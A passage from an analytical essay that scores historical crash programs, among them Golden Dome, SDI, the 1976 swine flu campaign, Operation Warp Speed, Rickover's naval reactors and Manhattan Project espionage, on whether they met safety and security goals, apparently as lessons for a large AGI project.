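The same untested code could still cause both kinds of failure. The software Parnas described might have failed to fire during an attack, a failure of protection, or fired when there was no attack, a failure of safety. An official deciding whether to switch on such a system would have needed to worry about both.

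### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered another attempt at national missile defense, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. He said the system would cost $175 billion and expected it to be "fully operational before the end of my term", in January 2029, according to AP (2026). The price has since risen to $185 billion. The Pentagon now aims for a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and a finished system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

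In May 2026 CBO estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. CBO had to assume a design because the administration had not released one, and it said the long-term cost of the real system was "impossible to estimate" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says*, 2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says outside estimates rest on wrong assumptions about a largely classified design.

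Most of the difference probably comes from the interceptors in space. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes 7,800 satellites to stop up to ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time. So many are needed because satellites in low orbits keep moving, and only a few are near any given launch site at the right moment. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years, so one full set would cost about $172 billion, almost as much as the Pentagon's whole budget for Golden Dome. Twenty years of service would take four sets, or about $686 billion. Development and other costs bring the space layer to $743 billion.

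Even this system would fall short of the shield Reagan proposed. The budget office concluded that it could handle an attack by a country such as North Korea, or a small one by Russia or China, but a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it. Expectations in Washington have also fallen. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping strikes on national leaders and attacks by rogue actors. Senator Angus King said at a September hearing that nationwide coverage appeared to be "not in the cards" (Novelly, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, 2026).

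Golden Dome has completed some tests, but none of the full system. The first two large tests, including one in New Mexico in June 2026, checked software and the links that carry data from sensors to weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The program's deputy director said in November that the command system had passed its tests "with flying colors", but officials have released few details. SpaceX and Northrop Grumman have finished ground tests for the space-based part, according to Mullick's *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (2026). The planned constellation of interceptors does not yet exist (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*).

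The program has at least begun with the software, as the Eastport Group wanted in 1985. But its tests can't reproduce a determined attack any better than tests could then. Defending against a handful of missiles is easier, and engineers can test such a defense more realistically, so Parnas's objection is weaker when the goal is smaller.

Golden Dome could run out of money before anyone learns whether it works. Nearly all its funding has come through one-off spending bills. In August, General Guetlein warned that "there is no Golden Dome" unless Congress prioritizes funding (Novelly, 2026). Senate appropriators have since proposed about $9.8 billion for fiscal 2027 through the regular budget, and the White House has asked Congress to allow $5 billion more in the meantime, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*. Golden Dome is unfinished and is not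 one of the ten programs, so it gets no score. If Congress cancels it next year, its clean safety record will mean as little as the Strategic Defense Initiative's.

### How to treat a canceled program

A critic could object that a canceled program really did leave people unharmed, whatever the reason. If the question is whether starting a crash program leads to harm, a program that collapses for lack of money is a harmless outcome, and an AGI project might collapse too. The objection is correct for that question. The overall chance of harm has two parts:

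chance of harm = (chance of completion × chance of harm if completed) + (chance of cancellation × chance of harm if canceled)

Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of completion, a 50 percent chance of causing serious harm if completed, and a 5 percent chance if canceled. The overall chance of harm is 32 percent. An insurer covering the project from its first day would want that figure, but a government deciding whether it can build the technology safely needs the 50 percent, because it plans to finish the project. Counting canceled programs as safe produces the kind of figure the insurer would want, which understates the risk of a completed project.

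If officials cancel a program because they find it would hurt people, their safety checks have worked and the program has met its safety goal. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation closed mainly because oil was cheap, and partly because of environmental problems. Cost, technical difficulty and the end of the Cold War stopped Reagan's missile defense plan. Neither record contains a clear decision to stop because the technology was too dangerous.

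Some harm can also occur before a cancellation, and a score of "not tested" should not hide it. Scoring each aim separately helps.

| Program and aim | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fuels: keep a large new industry from harming workers and neighbors | Not tested | Companies built about 2 percent of the planned capacity |
| Synthetic fuels: monitor emissions and health at funded plants | Partly met | Cool Water carried out a plan, but agencies disagreed about the rule and the government cut related research |
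| Strategic Defense Initiative: keep a deployed defense from causing accidental harm | Not tested | The program deployed nothing |
| Strategic Defense Initiative: protect Americans from Soviet missiles | Missed | This was the main objective and does not count as a safety goal |

Both programs therefore get an overall safety score of "not tested", which keeps them out of the success rate. The synthetic fuels score is less certain than the missile defense score. A strict scorer could lower it to "partly met", because Great Plains, the program's largest plant, broke its pollution limits for years. But the state, not the program, set those limits, and one plant's sulfur problem is weak evidence about the cancers and accidents that worried researchers in 1980.

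## Vaccine and naval reactor programs, where a safety check could stop the work

The 1976 swine flu program, unlike the synthetic fuels and missile defense programs, ended because officials thought it might be hurting people. Operation Warp Speed and the Navy's reactor program also gave someone the power to halt urgent work over a safety concern. How well that power protected people depended on who held it and what evidence they needed to use it.

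### The swine flu campaign of 1976

Early in 1976 a new influenza virus killed one recruit at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey, and made about a dozen others ill. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies against it, but doctors found no spread beyond the camp. A committee of outside experts met on March 10 to advise the government. Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair*, a history the government commissioned, reports that most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent but never compared their numbers.

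Odds like those could easily justify making a vaccine, but whether to vaccinate everyone before a second outbreak was a separate question. One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead the government to store the vaccine instead. David Sencer, who chaired the meeting and directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), did not pursue the question. His staff reasonably objected to waiting because a shot takes two weeks to protect anyone, and air travelers could spread flu across the country faster than that.

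Sencer then combined manufacturing and mass vaccination into a single "go or no go" decision, though only manufacturing was urgent. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that vaccine makers, who grew the virus in fertilized hens' eggs, were about to slaughter their roosters for the year. President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would offer the vaccine to the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million.

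Officials hoped to start vaccinating people in July and finish by the end of November. In June, insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, worried more about the cost of fighting thousands of baseless lawsuits than about the vaccine itself. The manufacturers then refused to bottle it. Congress hesitated over a liability bill until August, when a mysterious disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Tests soon ruled out swine flu, but the scare had revived the bill. Under the new law, people injured by the vaccine had to file claims against the federal government, which could then try to recover the money from a negligent manufacturer. By December 1978, people had filed more than 3,300 claims for about $3.2 billion, and the government had paid 11 of them, according to GAO.

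The insurers nearly stopped the program for reasons that had little to do with medical evidence. When Congress removed that obstacle, it also gave manufacturers less financial reason to worry about rare side effects.

In July, with no new cases anywhere in the world, Ford asked whether anything had changed. His senior health official, Theodore Cooper, told him that a pandemic was still possible and that its probability was still unknown. As Neustadt and Fineberg point out, an unknown probability cannot fall, so months without a case gave Ford no reason to reconsider. If Cooper had initially put the probability of a pandemic at 10 percent, and thought that a coming pandemic had an 80 percent chance of causing new cases by July, the absence of new cases would have cut his estimate to about 2 percent.

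The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held back almost 30 percent of the swine flu vaccine supply until it met the required potency, according to Ahart (1977), in *The Swine Flu Program*.

Vaccination began on October 1. Ten days later three people over 70 died after getting shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programs. This was a false alarm. A CDC official pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies die each day, and the states soon resumed vaccinating or said they would.

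The real side effect looked much less alarming at first. In late November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Denton Peterson, who ran the state's vaccination program, phoned CDC, where a doctor showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature and found earlier reports of the syndrome after flu shots. Within a week he learned of three more cases, and others turned up in Alabama and New Jersey. CDC surveyed neurologists in 11 states. Officials suspended the program on December 16 because of the preliminary rates CDC got from detailed investigations in four states.

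By then about 45 million people had been vaccinated against a pandemic that never came. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) later reported 1,098 cases nationwide over four months, 532 of them in people who had recently had the shot. Some of those 532 would have fallen ill anyway. The vaccine itself accounted for just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 in all. An early estimate of one death per 2 million vaccinations implies that about 20 people died. According to the medical journal NEJM, later flu vaccines have caused either no measurable increase in Guillain-Barre cases or about one extra case per million vaccinations.

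### Did the 1976 safety system work?

The program's safety monitoring worked well. CDC had set up a surveillance center to look for side effects, and officials stopped the vaccinations within a month of the Minnesota report, before all their advisers were convinced that the vaccine was the cause. Few drug programs of the time could have found such a rare side effect so quickly.

But the suspension prevented little of the harm. Vaccinations had already fallen to 2.3 million a week, so each additional week would have caused only about 20 cases. Stopping was also unusually easy because swine flu wasn't spreading. Sencer and Millar argue that if it had been, the benefit of vaccination would have far outweighed the risk. They are probably right, and officials would then have had good reason to continue. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a government would stop a program it still badly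 wanted.

An earlier check could have prevented all the harm. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that the government could have made the vaccine and waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, before using it. Ahart also called for formal review points whenever a decision rests on very limited data. With a trigger, nobody would have received the vaccine in 1976. But even skeptical state officials thought they would have needed about two months to vaccinate people after a new outbreak, and a virus like that of 1918 could have killed many people in that time.

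### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a plan to produce 300 million doses of safe and effective COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Six companies developed vaccines with the program's support, while foreign hackers tried to steal their research. The program's speed has since made it a model for other fields, and the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) proposes copying it.

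Companies normally wait for trial results before making a vaccine in bulk, because many candidates fail. Warp Speed funded large-scale production during the trials. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose the money and throw away the doses, but nobody would have received a bad vaccine. Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* reports that Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief science adviser, compared the work to driving a racecar and said his team had worked out which steps it could speed up and which it should not.

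Some shortcuts slightly increased the risk to volunteers. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials, and some ran certain animal studies at the same time as human ones. But GAO found that every company still collected safety data from a small group of people before starting a large trial.

The large vaccine trials had at least 30,000 participants each. Moderna's had about 30,000 and Pfizer's about 44,000, and half of the volunteers in each got a placebo. Independent boards monitored the results, and the companies paused trials when a possible safety problem appeared. AstraZeneca's American trial halted for more than six weeks in the fall of 2020 after a British volunteer developed a neurological illness. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial for 11 days.

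FDA also slowed the program by requiring companies to follow at least half of trial participants for two months after their last dose before it would authorize a vaccine. Most of the extra Guillain-Barré cases in 1976 had appeared within five weeks, which supported a two-month wait. The rule made authorization before the November election practically impossible, and the White House held it up. FDA published it anyway in October, in papers for its outside advisers, and the White House then gave way. The first two vaccines were authorized in December, each with about 95 percent efficacy.

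Even a trial that large will usually miss a very rare harm. If a side effect strikes a fraction *r* of people, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* vaccinated volunteers is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

A trial with 15,000 vaccinated volunteers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of a side effect that strikes 1 person in 5,000, but only a 14 percent chance if the side effect strikes 1 in 100,000. A trial of that size would probably have missed the Guillain-Barré problem of 1976. Regulators therefore had to keep monitoring safety after authorization. Doctors and patients reported possible side effects, and CDC compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the medical records of large health systems.

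That surveillance found two serious problems in 2021. One was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, which the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines sometimes caused, mostly in young men after the second dose. Israeli officials noticed it early, and the FDA added a warning in June. Among American boys of 16 and 17, doctors reported about 106 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine. Most of the patients went to the hospital, and most had recovered by the time they left. American officials continued to recommend both vaccines, but Sweden, Denmark and Finland, which had much the same evidence, stopped giving Moderna's to younger people.

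Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets. Doctors knew what to look for because similar cases had followed AstraZeneca's vaccine in Europe. In April 2021 FDA and CDC called for a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after only six reported cases in about 6.8 million doses. The pause was easier to order because Americans could get two other vaccines. The agencies lifted it ten days later and added a warning. By March 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases, about 3 per million doses, and nine deaths, and FDA soon restricted the vaccine's use.

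### Rickover's reactors

Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor program from the late 1940s until 1982. He also headed the corresponding office at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of reactors, so he could request a design for the Navy and approve it for the commission. The commission's safety advisers reviewed his plans, but day to day Rickover was both the strongest advocate for nuclear submarines and the main judge of their safety.

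This arrangement worked better than might be expected because Rickover was willing to delay his own project. In September 1954 a steam pipe burst during a dockside test of USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. The shipyard had installed weaker pipe than the design required, and nobody could be sure where else it had done so. Rickover had the yard replace all the suspect pipe before the ship went to sea. He later gave up on reactors cooled by liquid sodium, although they produced hotter steam, because they were hard to repair and small faults could disable them for a long time.

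Rickover controlled personnel as closely as machinery. He interviewed every officer who wanted to join, trained crews on working land-based reactors, and had captains report problems directly to him.

The Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed anyone. That claim comes from the program itself, and much of its work is secret. It has had small leaks, including one of slightly radioactive water from USS *Houston* that went unnoticed for about two years until 2008. But a serious accident at sea would be hard to hide for long. Other early reactor programs did much worse. An accident at an Army reactor in Idaho killed its three operators in January 1961. That July the reactor cooling failed on the Soviet submarine K-19, and eight men died of radiation within weeks.

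If the true accident rate were 1 in 2,300 per reactor-year, the chance of 7,000 reactor-years without an accident would be only about 5 percent, so the rate is probably lower than that. The early years are much weaker evidence because the fleet accumulated at most a few hundred reactor-years in the decade after *Nautilus* first sailed. A period of 300 reactor-years without an accident can rule out only rates above about 1 in 100.

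### The loss of USS *Thresher*

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed and sprayed seawater onto electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks, but ice apparently blocked the air lines. A later analysis of sound recordings suggests that an electrical failure came first.

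If the court was right about the joint, the shipyard had been warned. During the submarine's last overhaul, workers tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent below standard. If the rest were similar, *Thresher* had some 400 bad joints. The yard did not test all the joints, partly to avoid delaying the ship, and nobody with the authority to keep the submarine in port acted on the results.

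Rickover was responsible for the reactor but not for the joints. Operators needed several minutes to restart a reactor after a sudden shutdown, and *Thresher* could not drive itself to the surface without the reactor's power. Rickover's office later approved a faster restart. The rules that protected the reactor may have made the ship less safe.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program to keep water out of its submarines and get them back to the surface. For every part that matters to either aim, a shipyard must have written proof of what the part is made of, who installed it and how it performed in tests. The managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a requirement unless separate engineering and safety authorities agree. An uncertified submarine may not dive to its full depth.

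From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 20. SUBSAFE probably does not explain the whole difference, since many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats, but it's hard to believe it had no effect.

### Who could stop the work

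| Program | Who could stop it | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu | FDA | Before releasing each batch | Tests of safety and potency |
| Swine flu | Health officials, with Ford's agreement | During vaccination | Reports of side effects, with no threshold set in advance |
| Warp Speed | Companies, monitoring boards and FDA | During trials | An unexplained illness in one volunteer |
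| Warp Speed | FDA | Before public use | A large trial with two months of follow-up |
| Warp Speed | FDA and CDC | During public use | A handful of unusual cases |
| Naval reactors | Rickover | From design to daily operation | Tests, inspections and captains' reports |
| Submarines under SUBSAFE | Engineering and safety authorities | Before deep dives | Written proof for each critical part |

The checks worked best when people had to produce evidence before going ahead. The FDA could keep a COVID-19 vaccine off the market without proving it was dangerous, whereas in 1976 vaccination continued until someone found a reason to stop. Independence seems to have mattered too, especially when the White House wanted a faster authorization. Rickover's success shows that independence isn't always necessary, but a program that depends on one unusually stubborn person has no protection if his successor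 is less careful.

Three programs are too few to prove that these checks caused the results. Leaders who accept a strong check may be more careful in other ways. The programs also had advantages that many new technologies lack. The FDA and its predecessors had regulated vaccines for decades. Doctors could diagnose Guillain-Barré syndrome and knew roughly how common it was, and reactor crews could measure radiation. Vaccine injuries also occurred one at a time, so officials could stop after the first few, which would be impossible with a harm that struck everyone at once.

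### Safety scores

Warp Speed scores better than the 1976 swine flu program, even though myocarditis in teenage boys was about ten times as common as the extra Guillain-Barré cases of 1976. Regulators consider a vaccine safe if its benefits clearly outweigh its risks, and COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day when vaccination began. Counting any serious injury as a failure would lower Warp Speed to "partly met". The naval score covers reactor accidents. Including the safety of the whole submarine could lower it to "partly met" because of the loss of *Thresher*.

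| Program | Safety score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination | Partly met | Officials stopped after finding a rare harm, but the vaccine had already caused roughly 400 cases |
| Operation Warp Speed | Met | The vaccines prevented far more harm than they caused, and regulators acted on rare side effects |
| US naval reactors | Met | No known reactor accident, although most of the record dates from after the crash program |

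## Whether rivals stole the work

The Manhattan Project's leaders wanted to keep Germany and Japan from spying on the bomb work or sabotaging it. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, they assumed that both countries and the Soviet Union, then an ally, would eventually learn of the project and try to find out more. By early 1943 American agents were investigating Soviet spying on it. Stopping that spying was therefore an aim long before anyone knew the outcome, so it counts in judging whether the project met its goals.

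### Compartments and counterintelligence

The project's main defense was to limit what each person knew. Employees could see only the classified information their jobs required. Managers divided up factory blueprints so that no single reader could work out what a plant was for, and they spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. In June 1943 General Groves and his senior scientists listed what information the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could exchange and named the people allowed to exchange it.

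Many scientists hated these compartments. Leo Szilard, who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that the compartments had delayed the bomb by 18 months. He was probably exaggerating, since Ord traces much of the early delay to a badly run committee whose chairman filed away a crucial British report.

Compartmentalization limited what spies in minor jobs could learn. According to *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021), Oscar Seborer, an Army technician at Los Alamos, probably knew a good deal about the bomb's firing circuit but had only a narrow view of the whole. Compartmentalization could do little to limit Klaus Fuchs, who helped design the plutonium bomb and knew as much about it as anyone.

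Army agents also looked for leaks, often posing as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers. They handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked classified information, as well as about 100 of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks were careless talk. In one case, agents traced sermons by Protestant ministers in the South about the energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

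Security agents never confirmed any enemy sabotage inside the project. They broke up Soviet spying at the Berkeley laboratory in 1943 and in Chicago in 1944, though in Chicago a Soviet agent had already obtained considerable technical information. The Army usually had suspects fired or drafted them into harmless posts, and did not take them to court. One of them, the chemist Clarence Hiskey, "got away with it", according to the title of Klehr and Haynes's article *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

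*Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Groves's security forces caught no spies at Los Alamos, where the most valuable secrets were. They did not know what they had missed. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the project's internal history, written in 1944, credited prompt action with preventing the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information". By the end of 1944, Fuchs had been spying for about three years.

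### What the spies took

The plutonium bomb worked by implosion. Explosives shaped like lenses squeezed a ball of plutonium, and a small device at its center, the initiator, released neutrons to start the chain reaction. The implosion system was the hardest part of the bomb to design, and several spies passed on pieces of the design.

| Spy | Position | What he passed | When the public learned of it |
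|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British program, then at Los Alamos from August 1944 | British research from 1941, the plutonium bomb's design in 1945, and later work until early 1949 | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | The basic science of the implosion bomb, in October 1944 | 1990s |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the explosive lenses and initiator, in 1945 | 1950 |
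| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Details of the initiator, probably in 1945 | 2000s |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Documents and samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233, by 1945 | 1946 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Los Alamos | Probably details of the firing circuit | 2019 |

Moscow's first big success came earlier, in Britain, when John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary, sent it a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. British scientists had concluded in the report, two months before, that a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet program's scientific head, noted in 1944 that his latest batch of documents ran to about 3,000 pages, and another Soviet source later put the total at 10,000. According to Higgins's *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, detailed sketches of the American bomb reached the designer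 Yuli Khariton shortly before the Trinity test.

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. The historian David Holloway, quoted by Carnegie Corporation (1995), says Kurchatov suggested promising lines of research at seminars, and Soviet physicists then did the work themselves. That made the stolen papers more useful for choosing between methods than for avoiding experiments.

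### Why vetting failed

Groves put speed ahead of security when the two conflicted. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. An intelligence officer had warned about Oppenheimer's communist ties, but Groves considered him "absolutely essential to the project". The decision seems to have worked out, but a manager who accepts such risks for scientists who are hard to replace will sometimes be wrong.

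No American official made that kind of decision about Fuchs. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reports that British officials had cleared him for bomb work despite the concerns of MI5, their domestic security service, and that his colleague Rudolf Peierls vouched for him. Britain then assured Groves that it had cleared every member of its team. According to the FBI's file on the case, the Army sent the bureau Fuchs's name in March 1944 but never asked for an investigation. The bureau had agreed a year earlier not to investigate anyone on the project unless the Army asked.

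The US Army relied on a British security check of Klaus Fuchs that the British themselves doubted. MI5 did not warn the Americans. One of its officers wrote in 1944 that "it would not appear desirable to mention his proclivities" to them, BBC News reported when the files were opened.

The spies' motives also made them hard to spot. Soviet recruiters seldom offered scientists money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better and some spies found payment insulting. Hall thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. An investigator looking for debts or sudden wealth would have found nothing useful, and left-wing politics were too common among scientists to be a good guide to who would spy.

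The alliance gave Soviet intelligence good cover. The Soviet Union had a large staff in the United States to manage American aid. Its agents sent stolen papers home through the same airfield as the official shipments and called them "Super Lend-Lease" after the aid program. American officials also approved a Soviet request for a kilogram of uranium metal, though they deliberately sent an impure sample.

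Germany and Japan apparently stole very little from the Manhattan Project. In early 1944 the project's leaders reported that they had found no Axis espionage against it, only "suspicious indications". Their report is limited evidence, because the agents who looked for Axis spies missed the Soviet ones at Los Alamos. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on the question. He warned that Germany's failure to build a bomb proves little about what it learned, because officials there could have received information and disbelieved it. Still, no known German or Japanese work drew on stolen American designs. The project probably met its security goal against Germany and Japan, but it clearly failed against the Soviet Union.

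### How much time theft saved

Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years on its first atomic bomb. The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 to August 1949, about 49 months. If that estimate is right, the monopoly would have lasted 61 to 73 months without spying, so theft shortened it by a fifth to a third.

The case for two years depends mainly on when Soviet scientists learned about plutonium. Spies told Moscow in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium and that it would work in a bomb. Without the spies, Soviet scientists might not have learned this until August 1945, when the United States published an official account of the project.

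But knowing about plutonium in 1943 was of limited use to a program with about 20 scientists and only a couple of tonnes of uranium, when a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes. Soviet leaders also did not give the bomb top priority until after Hiroshima. Kurchatov thought that uranium captured in Germany brought forward his first reactor by about a year, which is as much as the lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying. An estimate that spying saved one year is therefore easier to defend than an estimate of two, although copying a tested design must also have reduced the risk that the first Soviet bomb would fail.

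About twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain knew much of the bomb's design without stealing anything. Yet it took almost six years from Attlee's decision in January 1947 to its first test, while the Soviet Union took four years from Hiroshima. If information had been the main obstacle, Britain should have been at least as quick. Stalin could put far more labor and money into mines and reactors than Britain could.

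American officials also had reasons unrelated to spies for expecting the Soviet bomb later than it came. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), drawing on a book by the historian Michael Gordin, notes that Groves had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, who did very well with what they had. Other forecasters underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could obtain.

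### How fast ideas leaked

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programs roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. Readers can roughly check this estimate against the dates he gives.

| Idea | Known in Britain or the United States | Known in Moscow through spies | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb is possible (MAUD report) | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
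| Plutonium would work in a bomb | May 1940 in theory; scientists isolated plutonium in early 1941 | March 1943 | 2 years 10 months from the theory, about 2 years from the isolation |
| A reactor can run on natural uranium if the uranium is arranged in a lattice | July 1939 as an idea; first working reactor in December 1942 | March 1943 | 3 years 8 months from the idea, 3 months from the reactor |

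The range is accurate only if a breakthrough means a demonstration. Two of the three lags are longer than two years when measured from the first idea. The estimate also covers only ideas that leaked to the one country that spied on a large scale. Germany, for instance, never learned that graphite would work in a reactor, so that lag can't be measured.

The reactor case shows that a rival may need to steal very little information. Soviet physicists had studied only uniform mixtures of uranium and graphite, and had concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium. When spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, the physicists reconsidered and found the lattice arrangement almost immediately. They could do the physics themselves but had lacked a reason to revisit their conclusion.

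Ord also gives the dates when the first five nuclear powers got each of three weapons.

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |

Theft helps explain only some of these lags. The one-year gap for the fusion bomb is misleading because the 1953 Soviet device got most of its power from fission. The first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. Spies had told Moscow about early American plans for a fusion bomb and about the properties of tritium, one of its fuels, more than three years before anyone published them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. But the early American design was a dead end, and American scientists didn't find a workable one until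 1951, when Fuchs was in prison. He had passed on a related idea in 1948, but how much it helped is still disputed.

Theft from the Americans explains almost nothing about missiles, since the Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental one in 1957. Britain's date is for Polaris missiles it bought from the United States. France and China started their bomb programs years after the others, so their long lags reflect when their governments decided to build more than how well anyone kept secrets. A thief who stole a bomb design still had years of construction ahead, whereas someone who copied an AI model's weights would have the finished model.

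### Theft from the other programs

Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and worked at Harwell, the country's atomic research center. He told MI5 that he began withholding some information there, but he kept passing material until February or March 1949, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*. MI5 had watched him for several months in 1947 and found nothing, but he had broken off contact with his Soviet handlers at the time.

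Fuchs was discovered through Venona, an American effort to decode Soviet wartime messages. It worked only because Soviet suppliers had issued some supposedly single-use code pages twice. The messages described an agent who had passed on a particular scientific paper in June 1944. The FBI identified the author as Fuchs when it received a copy of the paper on August 29, 1949, the day the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Officials could not use the secret messages in court, and the investigation produced no other evidence of spying, so his conviction rested entirely on his confession, according to The National Archives. His arrest also stopped talks with the United States and Canada on atomic cooperation, which Britain wanted, according to *What's the Context?* (2020).

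The US naval reactor program did better, as far as is known. The first Soviet nuclear submarine went to sea in 1958, more than three years after *Nautilus*, and there is no good evidence that its reactor came from stolen American plans. The wider submarine fleet did much worse. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union keys to coded naval messages for about 17 years. His former wife told the FBI about him in 1984. In 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, offered secrets about submarine reactors to another country, whose officials gave his letter to the FBI. Both men had security clearances, and in both cases the decisive tip came from outside the Navy.

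Hackers also sought secrets about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, investigated a 75-cent error in its accounts and found an intruder searching military networks for terms such as "SDI". Stoll created fake missile defense files to keep the intruder connected long enough to trace the call. The intruder was Markus Hess, a West German whose group sold what it found to the KGB. He broke into more than 30 computers but seems to have obtained little of importance, and the program never completed a missile defense whose secrets could be stolen.

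In July 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada accused hackers working for Russian intelligence of trying to steal COVID-19 vaccine research. American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers that month with looking for weaknesses in the networks of companies doing such research. In November Microsoft reported Russian and North Korean attacks on seven vaccine and drug developers and said some had succeeded. In the clearest loss, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency, a regulator, late that year, took documents on the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines and put some online, a few of them altered.

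No rival is known to have made a vaccine from stolen files. Russia's own vaccine, registered in August 2020, used a different technology from the Pfizer and Moderna mRNA vaccines. China did not approve a home-grown mRNA vaccine until 2023, which suggests that any documents its hackers obtained could not replace experience in making one.

### Thefts that nobody found

Undetected thefts can inflate the apparent success rate considerably. If rivals steal from 50 of 100 programs and investigators discover 30 of the thefts, 70 programs look secure, although 20 of them lost their secrets. The success rate appears to be 70 percent when it is actually 50 percent.

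Such records can change slowly, as they did for the atomic spies. Of the six in the table above, the public knew about one in 1949 and three in 1960. It took about half a century or more for the public to learn of the others. The historian John Earl Haynes said in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* that until Koval's case emerged, "we knew next to nothing" about how extensively Soviet military intelligence had spied on the project.

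Governments sometimes add to the delay after they find a spy. According to Pruitt, the FBI learned about Hall in the early 1950s but let him go because a trial would have revealed Venona. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019) reports that the FBI learned about Seborer in 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet Union, and that historians pieced the story together from a few dozen pages scattered through a huge release of FBI files.

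Accounts can also overstate espionage. Ord lists an unidentified physicist called "Perseus" among the main Soviet spies, but most specialists now think Soviet intelligence made him up, perhaps to protect real agents. Removing him would not change the Manhattan Project's score, because the other thefts are well documented.

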